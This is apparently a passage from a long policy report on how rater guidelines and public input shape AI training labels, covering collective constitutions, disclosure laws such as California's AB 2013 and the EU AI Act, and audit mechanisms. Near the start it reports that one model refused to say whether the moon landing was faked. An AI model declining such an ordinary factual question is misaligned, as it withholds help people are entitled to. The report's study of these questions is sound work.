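Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public's principles showed less stereotyping on all nine dimensions of a standard test and was about as capable and helpful as the other. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers chose such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use. No one measured how closely either model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points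 out.

OpenAI had the public judge specific answers instead of general principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their choices. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

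The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without it would show how much the Spec contributed.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that one accepted change reworded the guidance on political content. OpenAI declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and postponed a decision on erotica for adults, although participants had supported both, according to the news summary *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000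 global participants*. There was a serious reason for caution about political content, because participants judged one answer at a time, while a company also has to consider what happens if someone uses its model to send millions of tailored messages. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant.

Each approach makes up for a weakness of the other. Nearly everyone can support a principle like "be unbiased" and still disagree about what it requires in a given case, so the broad agreement that Huang and colleagues found may partly reflect how general the statements were. Ranking actual answers reveals these disagreements, but someone then has to infer a rule from the rankings.

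### Objections and replies

Demographic traits are poor substitutes for values. They accounted for only about 5% of the variance between raters in the eight safety datasets, and the balanced American subset of Community Alignment still leaned left. Sana and colleagues themselves call quotas "imperfect proxies for values".

Developers could add quotas for politics or moral beliefs, but each new quota makes it harder to find a panel that meets them all. Quotas for seven traits had already reduced a pool of 1,394 raters to a panel of 145. It is better to invite people at random from the whole population than to select from volunteers. If most take part, the panel will tend to match the population even on traits nobody measured. Random invitation costs more, though, and people who decline may differ from those who accept. Even a weak link between traits and values can matter when opinion is closely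 divided.

The choice of population is itself a value judgment. DemPO is designed to match American adults, but people all over the world use chatbots. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, although AI may affect them too. Developers also have to decide whether to give every person or every group an equal say. In *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models simulated the survey answers of demographic groups. Giving every group equal weight matched countries' real answers slightly better than weighting groups by size, which is partly explained by the models' tendency to make larger errors for bigger groups. The result therefore doesn't justify giving small groups more say when real people answer.

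Every rater pool represents some population, even if the developer accepts whoever signs up and nobody has chosen or described that population. If the developer states which population the panel should represent, critics can argue for a different one and recompute the weights.

A representative panel also reproduces the population's majorities, which can outvote the people a decision harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. The two-group score partly addresses this, but it protects only blocs large enough for the software to detect. If a rule would harm 5% of the people in each group, and only they vote against it while everyone else agrees, it scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and easily enters the constitution. The score can also block a rule that protects a minority, because any rule supported by less than about 72% of one group fails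 even if the other group supports it unanimously. Oversampling the affected people and reporting their votes separately would at least show whom a rule hurts. Huang and colleagues chose not to analyze votes by demographic group, citing privacy and their reluctance to claim that participants spoke for any group.

Developers usually still write the questions. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey, and Anthropic's project started with 21 statements from the researchers, seven of them based on the company's existing principles. Huang and colleagues doubt that these statements made much difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Other decisions probably mattered more. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, and reworded the winning statements as instructions for a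 model.

Participants can take over some of this work, as they did in PRISM by writing their own prompts. Both companies have also published their participants' responses, so anyone who thinks the cut-off was too high can lower it and see which principles would have been included.

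## Documentation templates and disclosure laws

Critics can recheck the panel results from Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies published the participants' answers, but few datasets come with such a record. Researchers have been designing templates for documenting datasets since 2018. The templates cover raters and guidelines fairly well, but using them is voluntary. More recently, California, the European Union and the US government have required some developers to document their data or models. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public who its raters were or what instructions it gave them.

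### Questions in the voluntary templates

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a template modeled on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Dataset creators use it to explain why they made the dataset, who collected the data and how much they were paid, how the data was labeled, and whether labeling errors will be corrected later. The questions about age and gender concern the people described in the data, not the raters, and no question calls for the text of the labeling guideline.

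Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language data in 2018. In a data statement, a dataset's creators report the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social background and training. They also report the guideline writers' demographics, which other templates leave out. Those demographics matter because when raters follow a detailed rule closely, as they did in a study by Röttger and colleagues, the labels mostly reflect the views of the rule's author.

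Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, go further. Several of their 25 questions bear directly on the values in the labels:

- What exactly did the instructions say, and how did the creators choose the wording?
- Which perspectives did they seek out, and which did they screen out?
- What demographic statistics do they have about the raters as a group?
- Does the rater pool include the communities that a model trained on the data will affect?
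- Did they analyze patterns of disagreement, and how do individual answers relate to the final labels?
- Would a change in some definition make the labels less useful?

Some of the questions go beyond demographics because relevant experience doesn't always follow demographic lines. Díaz and colleagues cite a project on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which people with ties to the community labeled images very differently from trained social work graduate students. Expertise can also lead to labeling errors. In another study they cite, medical experts were more likely than laypeople to mark a text as stating a medical relationship when it did not, because they already knew the relationship was real.

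The template comes with an invented example, a dataset of 20,000 tweets scored for toxicity. Its imaginary creators recruit people who have experienced online harassment, and expect them to find more tweets toxic than others would. They reject applicants who fail to mark tweets the team considered clearly toxic. They deliberately leave the definition of toxicity somewhat open, and assume that careless answers are spread randomly.

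A reader of the completed sheet can dispute each of these choices. The screening resembles OpenAI's test for the InstructGPT raters, which could exclude careful people who disagreed with the researchers. The assumption about careless answers fails if some raters paste the tweets into the same chatbot. An open definition produces descriptive labels, which are of little use to a platform enforcing a policy.

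Such a sheet would also have exposed the mismatch Hartmann and colleagues found between Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity and the scheme its raters used. Kivlichan worked at Jigsaw when *CrowdWorkSheets* appeared, but Jigsaw did not document the raters behind Perspective.

A sheet filled in once is a poor record of a guideline that changes often, as Apple's does. None of the three templates includes a question about which version of the guideline each label followed.

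Developers also have a good reason to withhold some information about raters, because detailed demographics can identify individuals. Suppose a developer lists the gender, age group, nationality and education of each of 40 raters. Two genders, five age groups, ten nationalities and three levels of education give 300 possible combinations, so many raters would have a combination no one else in the group shares, and a colleague could recognize them. Díaz and colleagues therefore ask for group statistics and warn creators to take extra care with published demographics. But group statistics don't show how any type of rater labeled a given item. To learn whether women and men disagreed, outsiders need either records linking demographics to labels or an analysis by the creators.

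### How often creators fill them in

Evidence on how widely documentation templates are used is patchy. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, which are short descriptions of datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had something in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. This suggests that popular datasets are much better documented, but even a filled-in section may contain no information about raters.

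Researchers find much less when they look for specific facts about raters. Saakyan and colleagues, for example, found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' location and demographics.

Dataset creators have weak incentives to improve their documentation. Collecting raters' demographics costs money and creates privacy duties, and honestly reporting disagreement among raters can make a dataset look unreliable. These burdens fall on the creator, while the benefits go mostly to later users and to people whose posts will be classified.

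### California's law on training data

A law can change those incentives. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation about a generative AI system's training data on their websites before releasing the system to Californians or substantially modifying it. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics for the documentation, such as the datasets' sources, their size and whether they contain personal information.

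Labels appear under the fourth topic, the types of data points. For labeled datasets, this means "the types of labels used". A developer could apparently comply by writing "toxic" and "not toxic". The law does not mention the raters, the guideline or how often raters disagreed.

Two other provisions might require more disclosure. One requires developers to disclose any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the datasets and its purpose, which arguably covers turning several raters' answers into a majority label. The other introduces the list of topics with "including, but not limited to", so the list is not exhaustive. But the law calls for only a "high-level summary", which it does not define, and Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that officials had issued no guidance on how much detail is enough.

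Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification if it materially changes how a system works. A company that rewrites its guideline, collects new ratings and retrains its chatbot may therefore have to post a new summary, though the summary would not have to mention the new guideline.

### What the companies posted

Apple (2026) writes that some labels come with the original data and others are "manually added by a human reviewer or automatically generated". It does not identify the reviewers or describe their instructions. Its examples are image captions and audio transcriptions, which involve fewer moral judgments than the harm ratings in Apple's leaked guidelines. Apple may use those ratings only to test its models, so their absence is not necessarily an omission.

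Apple's page also mentions judgments that few readers would think of as labels. The company removes "undesirable or unsafe" material from its training data, partly through "manual and algorithmic ranking of content". The page does not explain how anyone decided what counts as undesirable. It also does not describe any labeled examples behind the filtering, although safety classifiers usually learn from them.

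OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is less than 300 words long and does not mention labels. It refers to information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which could mean anything from an essay to a preference label. It also does not disclose the number of trainers, though some of the company's projects reportedly involve more than ten thousand contractors.

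A much smaller developer, Inflection AI, gave a more specific answer about labels. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes data points labeled for qualities such as "friendly or positive, repetitive or negative", so outsiders can tell that the company's models learn from judgments about tone. But what counts as friendly depends on the rater and the guideline, as in OpenAI's Project Lily, and Inflection AI discloses neither its raters' identities nor its guidelines.

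Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes Anthropic's page, which lists human preference data and "safety and adversarial data" among its types of data and mentions labeling services. Johnston calls the page the longest of the disclosures and on many measures the most detailed, but thinks it fails the law's minimum requirements. For example, it gives the size of the training data as "billions of tokens", which Johnston considers too low by a factor of at least ten thousand. Johnston also asked Claude to write a vague disclosure for an imaginary company based on the text of the law. Some phrases in the results were nearly identical to Anthropic's, so readers learn little about Anthropic in particular from those parts of its page.

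Anthropic's separate *Model Training Notice* gives slightly more detail about preference labels. It lists criteria that human reviewers use to judge responses, such as "quality, helpfulness, safety, and accuracy". A list like this doesn't show which criteria take priority. OpenAI reversed its own priorities among such criteria between training and testing InstructGPT.

Goodwin attributes the general vagueness to trade secrets. Companies see their methods of choosing and processing training data as something competitors could copy. This is a plausible reason to withhold a detailed guideline, which can take a lot of money and testing to write. It is a much less plausible reason to withhold rater statistics, because knowing that 60% of the raters are under 35 would hardly help a competitor build the same model.

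### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face" but considers the case worth following because of its constitutional arguments.

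In March 2026, the judge denied xAI's first request, which was to block enforcement while the case proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that to show the law takes a trade secret, xAI would have to identify information that qualifies as one. The judge also thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech.

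xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28. It is deciding only on temporary relief, and the constitutional questions remain open. Meanwhile the duty to disclose remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary that names similarly broad groups of data.

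California defends the law by arguing that people can use the summaries to compare systems and work out where biases come from. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its argument that courts should be more lenient toward laws that bring out accurate information about products, and that this law does not appear to burden xAI unduly. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, likewise calls transparency "often the first step toward accountability".

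Information about raters would be more useful for tracing bias than some of what the law requires, such as the date a developer first used a dataset. A law requiring that information would probably face a lawsuit similar to xAI's. The number of raters and their countries resemble the product information that California says it wants. A guideline on political answers is harder to defend as product information because it sets out the company's own editorial views, so a court might protect it more strongly. Even if California wins, its law requires neither kind of disclosure, and a broad victory for xAI could prevent future laws from requiring them.

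### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's most direct rules on labeling apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must have suitable practices for preparing data, including annotation and labeling. They must also examine the data for biases and state what they assume the data measure. Their technical documentation must describe the labeling procedures, and the Act uses the word "datasheets" for part of it.

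If a company trains such software on recruiters' verdicts of "suitable" and "unsuitable", a regulator can demand the documentation and see how the recruiters worked. An applicant whom the software ranks last cannot, because the Act does not require the company to publish the documentation. The public database of high-risk systems contains only basic information, and most chatbots and comment filters are not high-risk systems.

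These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must prepare technical documentation on how they obtained and selected their data, and give it to regulators on request. For the most powerful models, the documentation must also describe fine-tuning and alignment, the stage at which preference labels matter most. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, using the Commission's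 template.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows that template, is much more detailed than the company's California page. It gives the size of the text data as more than 10 trillion tokens, names the web archive Common Crawl as a source, and describes OpenAI's own web crawler. The template has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, but none for human labels.

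OpenAI lists human contributors under "other sources", where it writes that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve" and that experienced professionals helped to produce examples of office work. In the section on synthetic data, it names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that generated training material. It does not give similar details about the people, such as how many contributed, where they live or what instructions they had.

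The summary also applies to all later releases of the same model, so it could stay the same even if OpenAI changed its rules on flattery and retrained the model. Regulators may be able to find out more, but they have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may never learn what they saw.

### Federal purchasing rules in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets requirements for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

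Guidance from the White House budget office followed in December 2025, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, vendors must hand over:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model card, system card or data card, which are short descriptions of how a model or dataset was made and tested
- instructions and other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

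Agencies that want more than the minimum can ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for bias and training after the first stage. An agency could use these requests to ask what a vendor told its raters, but the minimum list doesn't include rater guidelines. The documents go to the agency, which has no general duty to publish them.

The main criticism of the order is that it replaces developers' values with the government's. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it says includes concepts like "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in August 2025 that the government was using its purchasing power to push its views on developers. A vendor who wants federal contracts now has a reason to tell raters to look for left-wing slant, as xAI reportedly did, but much less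 reason to tell them to look for right-wing slant.

The order's defenders can reply that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that a vendor can sell one version of a model to the government and another to the public. System prompts make that easy, but training a separate model on separate ratings is expensive, so a company may prefer to use one guideline for everybody. Apple dropped a mention of systemic racism from its guidelines four months before the order, so the order cannot have caused that edit. But the order does give federal vendors a financial reason to make similar edits.

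A vendor can also satisfy part of the neutrality rule by disclosing its judgments, for instance in a published specification. Disclosure is better than a ban because it lets users and critics judge the values themselves. But it works only if it covers the guidelines raters use, which can be far more specific than a public statement of principles.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have compared what the major developers disclose. In the first edition of their Foundation Model Transparency Index, ten developers met about 17% of the criteria on data labor, such as disclosing workers' location, wages and instructions. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed both the criteria and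 the set of companies, so the drop does not measure how much any company's openness declined. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

The index gives credit only for information about the model in question. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for instance, the assessors wrote that the company's privacy documentation "does not clarify specific sources of data relevant to Claude 4". Much of what companies posted in California would fail the same test, because a single page covers many models. But the index awards points for disclosure regardless of content, so a company that published a badly slanted guideline would score higher than one that kept a fair guideline secret.

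The table compares what outsiders or regulators can learn from each instrument if developers comply fully. For the templates, this assumes that creators choose to fill them in.

| Instrument | Rater traits | Guideline text | Changes | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Role and pay | No | Planned corrections and updates | Errors and noise in general |
| Data statements | Demographics of raters and guideline writers | No | No | No |
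| CrowdWorkSheets | Group statistics and screening | Full instructions | Planned updates, but no guideline versions | Analysis, and how answers became labels |
| California's AB 2013 | No | No | New summary after a substantial modification | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not specified | Labeling procedures, for regulators only | Updated documentation, for regulators only | Not specified |
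| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Not specified | Fine-tuning and alignment of the most powerful models, for regulators only | Updated documentation, for regulators only | Not specified |
| US purchasing rules | No | Only if an agency asks | Only if an agency asks | No |
| Transparency index | Whatever a company has disclosed about its data workers | Credit for disclosing instructions | Comparison between editions | No |

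## Mechanisms that could make developers answer for their labels

A developer could fill in every template and comply with every disclosure law without having to defend a label. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For training labels, the actor is the developer that recruited the raters and approved the guideline. The forum could be a court, a regulator, a customer or a journalist.

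Bovens counts more than legal penalties as consequences. He includes bad publicity and the work of ombudsmen, who in many countries can't punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. He insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He also separates accountability from consultation, which takes place before a decision. By this standard, the members of the public whom Anthropic and OpenAI consulted did not hold either company to account, because they contributed opinions and the companies decided what to do with them.

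### Does seeing a system give anyone power over it?

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that people often confuse disclosure with accountability. Exposure works by shaming, so it has little effect on a company that can withstand the shame. Data brokers, for example, have carried on despite years of calls for openness. A company can also release so many documents that nobody finds the important ones, and a system may change soon after outsiders inspect it. Disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and organize a response. *Transparent to whom* (2018) likewise argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account unless it has a critical audience.

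Apple's leaked guidelines fit this argument. Critics could see that Apple had removed a passage on intolerance, but nobody could make the company explain why.

The usual reply is that accountability still requires disclosure. Bovens calls open government a very important prerequisite, because a forum can't question conduct it doesn't know about. The state attorneys general who warned Meta about its chatbot standards could quote them only because someone had leaked the text. Both positions can be right. Disclosure is most useful when it gives a particular forum the information it needs to demand an answer, and some kinds of information serve that purpose much better than others.

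### Guideline histories with dates and reasons

A developer could keep every version of its guideline, record when and why it made each change, and note which version the rater followed for each label. A regulator or journalist could then ask why the developer removed a passage and check whether raters marked fewer answers as harmful afterwards.

Publishing every version of the guidelines, with reasons for each change, could produce too much text to check. Apple's contractor in Barcelona said it had received more than 70 guideline updates in a year. If each version were as long as the 125-page document from March 2025, publishing them all would produce more than 8,750 pages a year. A list of the changed sentences would be far easier to check. Developers could also give useless reasons, such as "clarified wording", which is true of almost any edit.

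The published history might also differ from the instructions raters receive. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts partly on a line that never appeared in its public collection of prompts. Raters are best placed to notice such a gap, though their instructions can be hard to keep track of. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a fact checker in Florida describes three or four revisions "back to back to back".

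Developers can reasonably object that people who post abuse will study detailed published rules and write posts that barely comply. For content filters, a developer could delay publishing changes by some months and give regulators the current version. The objection is much weaker for rules about a chatbot's tone, because hardly anyone could exploit knowing that raters penalize too many emojis.

### Releasing individual raters' labels

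*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* describes four levels of detail that dataset creators can publish: one final label per item, the share of raters who chose each label, every rater's labels under a code instead of a name, or those labels with the rater's demographics. The paper recommends publishing individual labels, preferably anonymously, and adding demographics where creators can do so responsibly. Users of the dataset could then choose how to combine the labels.

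Individual labels show whether the same raters keep disagreeing with the rest, which the share of votes hides. Suppose five people rate ten posts, and two of the five call each post toxic. The published share is 40% for every post, whether the same two people objected each time or the pair varied. If it was always the same two, they probably apply a different standard from the others. If the pair varied, the posts may simply be borderline.

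In one dataset the paper analyzed, 82 people labeled emotions in text. For disgust, 27 of them had an agreement with the majority labels (kappa) below 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement. Another dataset recorded raters' demographics along with their sentiment labels. White raters' average agreement with the majority was 0.42 and Black raters' was 0.37. This gap was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). Agreement did not differ significantly by gender or politics. An affected group could use such figures to show that majority voting leaves out some of its members, but it would still need somebody with the power to order a correction.

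Removing names doesn't fully protect raters. Suppose a colleague remembers how someone answered ten yes-or-no questions that split raters evenly. If answers to different questions are unrelated, any other rater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving the same ten answers. In a team of 40, the colleague could identify the person's record from those answers about 96% of the time. The colleague could then read that person's other labels, along with any political or religious affiliation listed in the file.

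Creators could give each rater a new code for every batch, but this would hide whether the same person objects consistently. They could instead release the full records only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. That protects raters better, but fewer people could see the records, and the creators would choose them.

### Relabeling a sample independently

An auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's raters. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 items at random from a developer's training data. The developer's raters had flagged 30% of them as harmful, and an independent panel flags 36%. If the two sets of labels were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

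√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,000) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

The six-point gap is nearly three standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about four times in 1,000.

This calculation ignores that both groups labeled the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. If the panel alone flagged 130 items and the developer's raters alone flagged 70, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points. The calculation also ignores that some raters are stricter than others. Suppose the share of items flagged varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each side uses 20 people who label 50 items each. The chance involved in which people are chosen then raises the standard error to about 3.5 points, and the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. With 200 people on each side, the gap would again be about 3.5 standard errors. An auditor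 therefore needs many raters as well as many items.

Even a reliable gap might have nothing to do with the raters. Task layout alone moved hate speech labels by 6.7 points in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, so a panel that used its own screens could produce the entire gap. The panel has to use the developer's own definitions, questions, answer options and layout, and the auditor has to combine the votes by the developer's rule. Having both groups also try the panel's preferred design would help to separate the causes. The results might look like this:

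| Who labels | Developer's design | Panel's design |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's raters | 30% | 35% |
| Independent panel | 31% | 36% |

Changing the design moves the result by five percentage points, compared with one for changing the raters, so the developer would have to justify its design more than its recruitment. If it had refused to share the design, the auditor would have had only the 30% and 36% results, and the developer could have blamed the gap on the panel's screens.

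Equal totals don't clear a developer either, because the two groups may have flagged different items. If each group flags 300 items but they have only 200 in common, they disagree about 200 others. Some disagreement is normal. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label a safety dataset, any two models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items. Having a second group of the developer's own raters label the items under the same instructions would show how much disagreement to expect between groups of the same kind of people.

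A developer could game the audit by having its most careful staff label the items it expects an auditor to check. The auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample only after the labels are final. Cost is a minor obstacle, since five labels per item at a dollar each come to $5,000 for 1,000 items. Interpreting the results is harder, because a gap between the developer's labels and the panel's doesn't show whose are right. The auditor has to say which population the panel represents and why its judgment should count, and someone needs the power to make the developer respond.

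### Inferring each rater's safety policy

If an audit finds a gap between two groups, a method that Oesterling and colleagues developed in 2026 could help explain what the groups do differently. It infers each rater's implicit policy from the labels alone. Language models first list concepts, such as "weaponry", and software marks which of them appear in each item. The method then searches for simple rules that reproduce one rater's labels. When the rater was GPT-4o, for example, the method learned to predict "unsafe" if a text involved weaponry, or if it involved types of drugs together with an exchange of goods or services.

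To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The inferred rules correctly showed the difference. Across five language models and two datasets, the rules matched between 71% and 83% of the models' labels. But they missed between 22% and 53% of the items that a model had called unsafe, so an auditor who relied on them could overlook much of what a rater objects to.

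The method also treats everything as safe unless some concept makes it unsafe. It can't learn that a rater excuses slurs quoted in news reports unless the concept list separates quoted slurs from other slurs.

Oesterling and colleagues then compared human raters' rules with rules learned from experts' labels for the same chatbot conversations. From this comparison, they found that some raters had judged the user's behavior as well as the chatbot's reply, which they classify as a misunderstanding of the task. Others considered it unsafe for a chatbot to ask follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the researchers classify as ambiguity in the guideline.

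The method can't distinguish misunderstandings from differences in values. The rule "unsafe if the user is offensive" fits both a rater who misread the task and one who understood it but thinks a chatbot should never chat politely with a bigot. The researchers concede that their models show what raters disagree about, "but not why". An auditor could remind both raters to judge only the reply, then give them new items to label. If a rater's labels no longer follow the rule, a misunderstanding is the more likely explanation. If they still do, the rater may hold a different view of what makes a reply safe. Asking raters for their reasons may also help, although the researchers point out that people often explain their decisions inaccurately.

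A developer could misuse such profiles by dismissing everyone whose rules differ from the experts'. This would remove dissenters along with careless raters, as OpenAI's screening test could. The developer would also be building a record of workers' moral judgments that they never agreed to provide. An auditor could instead apply the method to the developer. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that comparing raters' rules with those behind the expert labels could reveal the developer's own biases. If the experts marked criticism of the company as unsafe, and the published guideline didn't mention such criticism, the auditor could ask the developer why.

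### Appeals by affected groups

People who think a label has harmed them usually have nowhere to complain. Suppose a news site's filter blocks a comment containing the sentence "I am a gay man", which Jigsaw's early classifier scored as toxic. The site may restore the comment if the writer asks, but the filter will keep blocking similar comments because nobody has changed the labels or retrained the classifier.

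An ombudsman could take up such complaints for a whole group. The group would collect examples, and the ombudsman would ask the developer which labels and guideline passage had caused the errors. The developer could answer only if it had recorded the rule behind each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes. The ombudsman could then recommend a new rule and have raters relabel the affected items. According to Bovens, ombudsmen usually depend on others, such as parliament, to enforce their recommendations. An AI ombudsman would need a regulator or legislature willing to enforce its recommendations.

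Appeals work best when the people affected can see the decision. A writer may notice that a comment was blocked, but a chatbot's user never sees the answer that raters ranked lower and so can't object to the ranking. Groups with lawyers will also file more complaints, and a coordinated campaign could submit thousands. An ombudsman should therefore test a complaint by having people relabel a random sample of the disputed items, not by counting how many people complained.

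It can also be hard to tell who speaks for a group. Giorgi and colleagues found that members of targeted groups sometimes saw less hate in posts about their own group than other people did. An organization that asks for stricter labels may not have its members' support, so the sample should go to many members of the group, not only its representatives.

### Conditions in purchasing contracts

Customers can impose consequences without a new law. A government agency or hospital that buys a model could make the contract conditional on the developer providing a dated history of its guidelines, letting the buyer commission an independent relabeling, and allowing raters to talk to the buyer's auditor.

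In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva, a researcher at SOMO, a Dutch organization that studies multinational companies, urges governments to use public procurement in this way. Amazon's cloud marketplace, by contrast, screens labeling vendors for security and for whether their employees sign nondisclosure agreements. Silva found no indication that it screens for working conditions.

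Purchasing conditions protect the buyer's interests, which may differ from those of the people the labels affect. An agency can demand information and keep it confidential, or use its buying power to impose its own politics, as critics say the US government does through its rules on "woke AI". Small customers have little bargaining power to set such conditions.

The conditions should also bind the developer directly, whichever vendor it uses. According to Silva, one client can provide between 14% and 48% of a labeling vendor's revenue. Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen in 2024, about a year after raters on the project won a raise, and said it wanted to improve efficiency. The timing doesn't show that the raise caused this, but vendors have good reason to fear losing a client if their work becomes more expensive.

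### Raters who speak despite confidentiality agreements

All these mechanisms depend on the developer's records being accurate. Raters are among the few people who can contradict those records, but many are afraid to. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025) describes how researchers approached data labelers and content moderators in several countries for a report by the labor rights organization Equidem. In Colombia, 75 of 105 declined to talk, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organizers blamed nondisclosure agreements, but people also refuse interviews for other reasons, so the figures can't show how many the agreements silenced. Adio Dinika, a researcher quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Data workers in their own voices*, warned that workers who take part in such projects face consequences because some still work for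 the companies they describe.

Raters who speak about their work provide information that no template collects. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them, most of them anonymously. Only 14% considered the standards for keeping their job completely clear. A former worker on the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A rater of Google's models said that people were told to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, about things they didn't know instead of researching them. Labels made this way could partly repeat the judgments of the model they were supposed to improve. The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, so it can't show how common such practices are.

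Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee want nondisclosure agreements to cover only proprietary data, so that workers can discuss their working conditions. They also want to protect whistleblowers at subcontractors in every country. They mention a partial precedent, the US Speak Out Act of 2022, which limits nondisclosure agreements in sexual harassment cases.

Their proposal would help raters more than anyone trying to trace the values in labels, because a company will probably treat its guideline as proprietary. A tutor at xAI could then complain publicly about pay, but not about an instruction to look for "woke ideology". A further exception could let raters show their instructions to a regulator or auditor in confidence, though it should exclude users' private conversations, which some raters also see. The regulator could check a rater's account against the guideline history, which would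 also show if a disgruntled rater had misquoted the rules.

Legal protection does little for workers who can lose their work without explanation. In the American survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. One respondent was locked out for three months after what looked like an automated flag, and returned only because a manager intervened. AWU-CWA and TechEquity therefore ask for independent appeals against suspensions as well as freedom to speak. If vendors had to give reasons for suspensions, they would find it harder to disguise retaliation as quality control.

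Unions can also raise a complaint without revealing which rater made it. In 2024, workers at Accenture who write help pages for Google won a contract that bans software for monitoring their keystrokes and guarantees 30 days' notice of layoffs. Organizing carries risks, though. Silva cites reports that GlobalLogic, another Google contractor, fired workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions. In *This is Capitalism*, Luciana (2026), a pseudonymous annotator on Apple projects in Spain, describes colleagues who refused tasks, went to court and formed unions. Luciana calls these efforts "small stones in a powerful gear mechanism" and asks legislators and the public for more support.
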